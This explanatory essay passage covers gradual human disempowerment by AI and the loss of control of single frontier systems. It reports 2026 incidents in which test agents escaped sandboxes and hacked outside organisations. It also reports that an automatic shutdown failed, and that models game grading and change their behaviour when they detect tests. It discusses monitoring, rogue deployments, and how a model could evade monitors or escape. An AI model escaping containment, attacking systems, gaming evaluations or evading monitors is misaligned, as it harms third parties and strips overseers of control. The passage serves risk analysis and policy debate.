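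She concludes that governments need many bodies to monitor accumulative risk, each watching one sector and sharing data with the others, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Unsanctioned AI would weaken such a network. For example, an insurer can't tell its regulator about agents it doesn't know about, so the regulator can't pass that information on.

### Whether approval matters

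In 80,000 Hours' scenario, leaders adopt AI first. A financial firm deploys AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These leaders have the authority to adopt AI and no reason to hide it, and their success encourages competitors to follow.

Kulveit's argument would barely change if every unsanctioned AI deployment disappeared. Companies would still save money by replacing staff, and governments would still compete with one another. The insurance analyst would go back to copying figures by hand, but her employer could buy an approved agent for the same job a month later.

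If organisations approved no AI but employees kept using it in secret, the analyst would keep her job and her wage, and the government would still collect tax from her and her employer. Institutions would depend less on human thought, but they would depend on people's labour almost as much as before. Removing someone from the payroll requires a manager with authority over hiring, and an employee secretly using an AI agent can't cut a department's budget or change the law. Unsanctioned use alone would therefore do little to disempower people.

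Unsanctioned deployment can still make the process faster and harder to see. The analyst doesn't have to wait for purchasing and review, and because she hides her agent, her employer's figures count its output as her own productivity. By the time anyone decides whether AI should do the work, the team may already depend on it.

Unsanctioned use probably matters most because it could undermine the proposed remedies. One of these, which 80,000 Hours lists among Kulveit's suggestions, is a legal requirement for human oversight. Suppose a law requires a person to review every loan refusal. A reviewer with 80 files to clear by five o'clock could ask a chatbot whether each refusal looks reasonable and sign what it recommends. The bank would have complied on paper, but a person would no longer be making the judgement. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have incentives to delegate regardless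 of the law, and the surveys of employees who hide their AI use suggest that many would do so.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. The analyst and her agent are a team of this kind. If such teams win business because they are faster, but their output reflects human values less well than people's own work would, important work could drift away from those values while people still appear to be doing it. *Who's in Charge?* also cautions that deferring to AI isn't harmful in itself; the harm depends on whether the person ends up with, for example, a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really her own.

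### A benefits office that can no longer work unaided

A hypothetical benefits office shows how the two kinds of adoption could combine. It has 35 caseworkers, each working 35 hours a week, and receives 1,200 claims a week. Reading a claim, applying the rules and writing the decision takes an hour, so the staff have just enough time.

One caseworker starts using an unapproved AI tool to draft her decisions. She reads every file and corrects the drafts, and each claim now takes her 20 minutes. Her colleagues copy her, for the same reasons people work around other slow procedures. Soon the whole week's claims take 400 of the 1,225 working hours available.

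Nobody has lost much influence yet, because all 35 people know how to decide a claim and could go back to the old method the same day if the tool vanished. But the managers, who may not yet know about the AI, see that the backlog has gone and don't replace caseworkers who leave. Employees' secret use of AI can change the figures on which managers base hiring decisions, even though the employees have no authority over those decisions.

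Eventually the managers find out, approve the tool and set a target of 20 minutes a claim. Three years later the office has 12 caseworkers. Without AI they could decide 420 claims a week, leaving 780 undecided. After 13 weeks, more than 10,000 people would be waiting. The office would need 23 more trained caseworkers to handle all its claims without AI again.

| Stage | What people lose | How they could recover it |
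|---|---|---|
| Staff secretly use AI for drafts | Some of the caseworkers' own judgement, and the claimants' chance to object to the use of AI | Staff go back to the old method at once |
| Managers leave vacancies unfilled | The spare staff needed to work without AI | Managers recruit again while experienced staff can still train newcomers |
| Managers approve the tool and set faster targets | Time to question a draft | Managers relax the targets and have staff decide some claims without seeing a draft |
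| Few people remain who have ever decided a claim unaided | The ability to tell whether the AI applies the rules properly | The office borrows staff from elsewhere and trains new ones |
| Other offices, the appeals body and the ministry have made the same change | Independent people who could check decisions, train others or propose a different policy | The legislature pays to rebuild those skills and accepts delays in the meantime |

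Depending on a tool is different from losing influence. The office also depends on electricity, which doesn't decide who receives a benefit. If the legislature raised the payment for disabled children and the AI applied the new rule correctly, voters would have as much influence over the outcome as before, and perhaps more if the old staff had made many mistakes.

People start to lose influence when they can no longer tell whether the system follows the rules, or can no longer act on what they find. A caseworker might notice that a claimant missed a deadline because of a hospital stay, and use her discretion to accept the late form. She might also object to a cruel instruction or leak it to a newspaper. According to Kulveit and colleagues, officials' discretion has helped keep states responsive to people. An AI might make allowances too, but only if whoever configured it wanted it to, and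 nobody in the office would be able to refuse a cruel instruction.

The managers' targets also create Christiano's problem. The ministry can measure how fast the office decides claims and how many claimants appeal. If the AI learned to write refusals so discouraging that fewer people appealed, both measures would look good.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a similar path for government, in which human judgement is bypassed, then expertise is lost, and finally changes occur that nobody can reverse. The office reaches only the second stage. It can borrow staff from other offices as long as some still employ people who do the work by hand, and its loss of expertise becomes much more serious only when none do.

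### What ownership and votes would protect

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, doubts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people would lose all economic influence, because they own the companies, land and machines. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. He accepts that this points to a great concentration of wealth, but some people would remain in charge.

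Political rights could protect people in a similar way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is a legal proposal for organising AI agents into corporations with human owners. It answers the worry about disempowerment partly by pointing out that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can keep formal power after losing real influence. The British government acts in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how it spends the taxes it collects for him. Shares and votes likewise depend on a state that enforces property rights and carries out what voters decide. But the English kings' loss of power did not go unnoticed. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II fled the country when William of Orange invaded. This history weakens the reply because it suggests that people fight over such losses when they see them coming.

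Davidson's argument also gives little reason to expect people who own no capital to keep their influence. They could lose nearly all of it while a few executives and officials kept theirs. For most of the population this might feel much the same as losing influence to AI, but it would not be loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because someone could still stop the machines.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) considers whether laws would still protect people from a powerful AI that no longer needed human help. In its model, this protection is secure only while the AI would lose more by doing without human help and fighting people than the share of resources that people need. Suppose people need 4 per cent of what the economy produces. If the AI would lose 3 per cent by doing without human help and another 3 per cent by fighting, it does better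 to leave people their share. Once it no longer needs human help, it would lose only 3 per cent by fighting and gain 4 per cent, so it does better to fight.

Laws could still hold if somebody enforced them regardless of what the AI preferred, but the paper points out that the outcome would then depend on whose interests the enforcer serves. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on law alone. However, it applies to an AI that wants what people have, so it doesn't help the version of the argument in which no AI seeks anything for itself.

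### Whether institutions would adapt

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups were.

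He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of worker protection than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over companies. If some countries keep people in important roles, others can learn from them, and a loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe as global may stay regional.

These are good reasons to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would reduce that need. Christiano thought that countries that restricted AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička predicts serious social conflict, which could restore people's influence or leave them worse off.

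Unsanctioned use might also weaken resistance. People protest when an employer announces that AI will replace them. The caseworkers in the benefits office brought in the AI themselves, and it made their work easier. When the managers later stopped filling vacancies, they made no announcement that the caseworkers could protest against.

Davidson argues that a sudden takeover might leave no chance to respond, whereas people can study a gradual process while it is happening and correct it with better tools than they have now. He concludes that much of the work could wait. But more time helps only if people can see what is changing. A ministry that counts only approved AI systems would have recorded nothing at the benefits office during the period when the change was easiest to reverse.

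### AI that works for people

Handing decisions to AI could also be an improvement. Davidson points out that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that well-aligned AI might govern better while giving people more effective control over what happens to them. A claimant who can't afford a lawyer could use an AI adviser to check the office's decision and draft her appeal. A caseworker's unapproved tool might find a payment the claimant didn't know she could ask for.

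Davidson finds it hard to see how the heads of the main governments and AI companies would all lose power if researchers had solved alignment. These leaders are few enough to negotiate with one another, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose power. He guesses that such scenarios are a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is one researcher's rough judgement after a couple of days with the paper, but few others have estimated the likelihood.

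One reply is that good advice may come too slowly. Suppose two companies both have excellent AI advisers. One asks its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and the other asks for the same thing on condition that people stay in charge. If that condition puts the second company at any disadvantage, the first will steadily pull ahead. How much this matters depends on how large the disadvantage is and whether a company can survive in second place, and nobody knows either. Governments already stop companies from gaining an advantage through child labour or unsafe factories, so competition doesn't always reward the most ruthless company.

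Another reply is that an institution's AI would serve the institution. If the ministry wants to save money, a perfectly obedient tool in the benefits office will help it do so. The claimant's own adviser would help to balance this if she could afford one as capable as the ministry's tool and the law allowed it to challenge decisions.

Davidson also doubts that AI would remain only slightly misaligned for long, because companies would use vast numbers of AI systems to research alignment. If those systems were trustworthy enough to make progress, they would help to produce better-aligned ones. The danger would be power-seeking AI, rather than slight misalignment, if they sabotaged the work. He allows that slight misalignment might persist, for example because companies could make truthful AI but found that customers preferred flattery.

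### From dependence to permanent loss

People could come to depend on AI almost everywhere and still be able to regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats widespread dependence and permanent loss of influence as separate claims that need separate evidence. In its account, people first transfer important decisions to AI, then lose meaningful influence over them, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. People haven't reached permanent disempowerment as long as they keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

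Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", which suggests that reversing it would have consequences no one could bear. As already described, they argue that competitors would overtake any country that tried to reverse course, and that the companies that had gained from AI would oppose the attempt. Both reasons are plausible, but they have not shown how severe these consequences would be. Davidson complains that the paper is too abstract to judge on this point and asks for examples of specific harmful choices that leaders would feel forced to make.

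Christiano has offered a more definite obstacle. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. He suggested that this would become impossible to reverse, because nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want it reversed and could prevent it. This would make the loss permanent, but it requires AI systems that have their own preferences and are willing to act on them. Without such systems, the obstacles are the cost of retraining people, the disruption while they learn, and opposition from people who profit from the existing arrangement. Societies have overcome obstacles like these before, though never when so much of their work depended on machines.

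The benefits office could have kept its ability to decide claims without AI for little extra staff time. If its staff had decided 5 per cent of claims, or 60 a week, without the tool, each would have taken 40 minutes longer. That adds up to 40 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Some staff would have stayed in practice, and the office could have compared their decisions with the AI's. But managers would have had to start before the experienced staff left, and for part of that time they didn't know the office was using AI.

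## How control of a single frontier system could be lost

Losing control of a single frontier system would require a powerful system that departs from its developer's wishes and a developer that can't stop it. By contrast, people could lose influence to AI gradually even if every system followed its instructions.

Losing control of a single frontier system requires four things at once. The model must be able to carry out a plan over days, find weaknesses in computer networks and detect when someone is testing it. It must also have goals or habits that conflict with what its developer wants. A bad habit may be enough, since a model that has learned to finish its task by any means might break into a server solely to get the answer stored there. The model also needs computing power to keep running and network access to reach other machines. Finally, the developer's safeguards have to fail: the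 barriers around the test environment (often called a sandbox), the monitoring of the model, and the means of switching it off.

These conditions tend to occur together. A more capable model is better at getting past safeguards, and a developer has good commercial reasons to give its best model more computing power and wider access. Treating the conditions as independent would therefore make the outcome seem less likely than it is, as it would for the distributed route. But an escape isn't yet loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because people may still be able to stop the system without unacceptable losses.

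### Why one failure could outweigh thousands

If agents like the insurance analyst's failed at ten thousand firms, they could leak many files and spoil many reports, but none could alter the model they all run on.

A model used inside its developer might be able to compromise the models that other organisations later receive. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which reports conclusions from a two-day workshop of 20 specialists, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn that once agents do most of a developer's research, agents with misaligned goals could tamper with the next model's training data or falsify the results of safety experiments. Customers would then receive the flawed model through an ordinary release, and one failure at the developer would cause failures in thousands of offices.

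Clymer and colleagues also worry that a system that copies itself out of the company, or is stolen, could keep improving and might become extremely dangerous only months or years later. They think the danger becomes most serious once AI can quickly improve to a level where it could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They define this threshold as the ability to reach that level within about a year, with a handful of human helpers and less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training.

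That last allowance is generous, because a system hiding on rented or stolen servers would have a tiny fraction of a developer's resources. A model could therefore cross the threshold and still improve slowly after an escape. The definition better fits a system that stays inside the company and misuses the company's machines. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative and accept that AI may never cross the threshold.

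Buck Shlegeris, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, gives another reason why a single failure could matter so much. Unless an AI is far cleverer than people, it has to take many actions to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards could catch it at any of them. Getting a copy of the model to run outside the safeguards may take much less work, and the copy can then act far more freely.

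Suppose monitoring has a 1 per cent chance of catching any one suspicious action, and a harmful plan needs 500 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 per cent. But if the model finds a place the monitoring doesn't cover and does all its work there, the monitoring won't catch the plan, however many actions it takes.

### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

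In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached the internet and hacked other organisations. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident in which agents left messages for one another, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). An outside testing company had made a configuration mistake, and a model Meta was developing got online and hacked another party's system.

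Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, whereas somebody had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access. Anthropic's case is therefore weaker evidence that models can defeat barriers, but it is just as good evidence about their behaviour, because a model given internet access by mistake doesn't have to attack anyone.

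The fullest public account of the OpenAI incident comes from a party suing the company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had missed earlier signs of escape and, by its own account, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch. According to Bonta, OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. "Lost control" is used here in its weaker sense, and the cases may range from trivial to serious. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give him the details that would show how serious they were.

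On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. A month later, a research model gained limited internet access anyway. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

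Detection had improved a great deal since July, from days to minutes, while stopping the model had turned out to be a separate problem. The safeguards that OpenAI described on 18 November deal with both. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) lists them:

- Research models train without live internet access.
- Teams of OpenAI's own models keep trying to break through the barriers, so that staff can find weaknesses first.
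- Monitors follow everything that frontier research models do, and if one reaches the internet, the system pauses its work automatically.
- Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt.
- A model has to pass a safety review before employees use it, and another before the public does.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, so they exclude the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes to reach staff, who then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. The automatic pause removes that delay when a model gets online. For other suspicious behaviour, a person presumably still has to decide whether to pause the work. OpenAI does not claim its barriers are unbreakable.

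METR, an independent evaluator, concluded from a study in early 2026 that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026).

The disclosed incidents met all four conditions of the single-system route in a mild form. The models were capable enough to break into outside systems, they did so against their developers' wishes, they had computers and a network, and the safeguards failed. The incidents fell far short of the outcome Bengio and colleagues describe. The two and a half hours in September were embarrassing for OpenAI, but the company stopped the model, and doing so caused it little harm.

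### Christiano's warning

In 2019, Paul Christiano described a slow failure driven by measurable targets, but he gave a much more urgent warning in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he began his talk by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military.

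EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10 per cent within one year, and at nearly 50 per cent within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant 10 per cent a year would give only 27 per cent over three years, so he seems to expect the danger to grow, although the condition on the longer forecast may explain part of the difference. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year at one in three, if nothing slows progress. If that figure and the 10 per cent rest on the same assumptions, he thinks such a system would take over roughly three times in ten.

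*‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano told Patel that developers' repairs to the grading should help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no current method a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while improving one another.

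Testing may not reveal the problem in time. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A developer with a long record of clean tests might then know only that its model behaves well during tests.

Christiano also thinks that a hostile system would have human help. It could recruit allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another. If a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies, which would make it harder for the authorities to act.

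He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but gave the interview as a private citizen. He advises AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which is unwelcome advice in the industry. His reason is that a company whose rivals have stolen its system can no longer risk slowing down. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

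### Reasons to doubt the forecast

Someone could accept every fact about the incidents of 2026 and still think a takeover unlikely. The California Attorney General regards talk of "rogue" AI as a distraction from the simpler explanation that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack was foreseeable. On this view, AI companies need to learn to contain what they make, as chemical companies did with help from courts and regulators. Detection improved between July and September, which suggests that ordinary engineering can make quick progress on this problem.

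As far as anyone has shown, the agents were also only trying to complete the tasks that OpenAI had set them. A takeover would require a model with an aim that outlasts its task, and many copies would have to pursue that aim together for weeks without any of them revealing the plan. They would face opposition from governments and security companies, which have capable AI of their own. Taking power in the physical world also involves soldiers, factories and power stations, which move more slowly than software. Shlegeris's point about the number of actions a catastrophe takes also suggests that a takeover would be difficult, as long as the safeguards are running.

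Christiano's percentages are one well-informed person's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. The larger figure is based on the assumption that companies do nothing, but at least one has twice stopped training its best models.

These arguments explain what has already happened, but they offer less reassurance about the future. If a failure was foreseeable and happened anyway, there is little reason to trust the next set of precautions, particularly at a company racing its competitors. Models also do longer tasks each year, so the difference between a habit that lasts for one task and an aim that lasts for months is shrinking. Bonta himself does not dismiss the danger, and his complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

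The incidents are good evidence that containment at leading developers has failed repeatedly, with models much weaker than the ones Christiano fears. We can't infer from them whether the chance of a takeover is 50 per cent or 1 per cent, because none of them tested whether people could regain control from a system that was trying to keep it.

### What concentration makes easier

Few companies train frontier models, so outsiders who want to examine the most dangerous systems know which ones to approach. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single project. A comparable study of unsanctioned agents would have to cover millions of employers, many of which couldn't say which agents their employees were running.

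A large developer can also afford monitoring that no insurer would buy. OpenAI's system examines the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and passes anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Central control also makes it easier to stop a model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system connected to every research job in which a model produces output. The system can stop that output, which also stops if the system breaks down. The developer knows where its data centre is and, as Shlegeris notes, can shut down the whole building as a last resort. None of these measures works on a copy of the model outside the data centre, and they apply only partly to models that employees already use. Once a model has passed the first review, OpenAI's staff can use it with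 access to the internet and the company's systems.

Frontier developers also have legal duties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in the autumn. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc.

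It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped or went astray during tests, before release. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. If the experts are right, the exemption covers much of the period in which loss of control of a single system would begin.

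The other advantages depend heavily on the developer's own conduct. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes that no frontier training run of the kind it paused should continue without structured safety documents, but it treats a full safety case, an evidence-based argument like those required in aviation and nuclear power, as something to build towards. In *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, The Next Web doubts whether such restraint will hold under commercial pressure. A company with five competitors may choose not to halt its own model even if it can do so in 35 seconds.

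### Where the two routes meet

Employees of AI developers work to deadlines, and security requirements can slow them down. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs had to wait until staff could move them into safer environments. In the terms of older research on workarounds, a researcher whose job is delayed has a goal and an obstacle, and probably more than enough skill to get around it. She might run the job on an experimental model outside the monitored environment, intending to clean up afterwards. Redwood Research's Shlegeris counts it as a "rogue deployment" when employees run a model without authorisation, whether they do it for personal gain or skip the safety steps out of laziness.

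Her shortcut is an ordinary unsanctioned deployment, made with the same good intentions as the analyst's. But the model may be more capable than any on sale, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections while it experiments. She has supplied the computing power and disabled the safeguards herself, so the only remaining questions are what the model can do and how it tends to behave. A system like Control Room should make such shortcuts harder, since it connects every research job. Nobody outside the companies knows how often employees attempt them.

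Unsanctioned deployments at other organisations could also help a frontier system that had already escaped. It would need machines to run on and accounts to act through, and it would be least likely to be noticed where people were used to activity they couldn't explain. An insurer that can't tell which emails its staff wrote and which came from their agents would struggle to spot an intruder. Such a firm would already have the confusion that Christiano expects an AI to create deliberately.

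Open-weight models make unsanctioned deployment a more direct path to loss of control. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is some months behind the best closed models. An employee who runs it on a server her department controls has a strong model that no provider monitors. People can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safety training.

Hardware limits, for now, what employees can run without approval. A model near the frontier needs far more memory than an office laptop has, so an analyst would have to use one of her firm's servers or rent one, and either would leave a trace in the accounts of the firm or the rental provider. A smaller open-weight model would fit on her laptop and, though less capable, could still be a concern, because open models have also broken out of sandboxes, according to The Next Web.

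The delay of some months also affects how much a developer's caution can achieve. If the delay stays the same, an ability that makes OpenAI stop training in August could be available on unmonitored machines by the following spring. The pause would still give banks and hospitals time to repair weaknesses that the new models can find. Clymer and colleagues value slower spread because it lets developers settle on safety practices before more of them reach the frontier. They also think spread can strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few companies, and they are unsure whether these benefits outweigh those of slower spread. They favour caution once models can improve rapidly to the point of causing extreme catastrophes, until society has shown that it can withstand the attacks.
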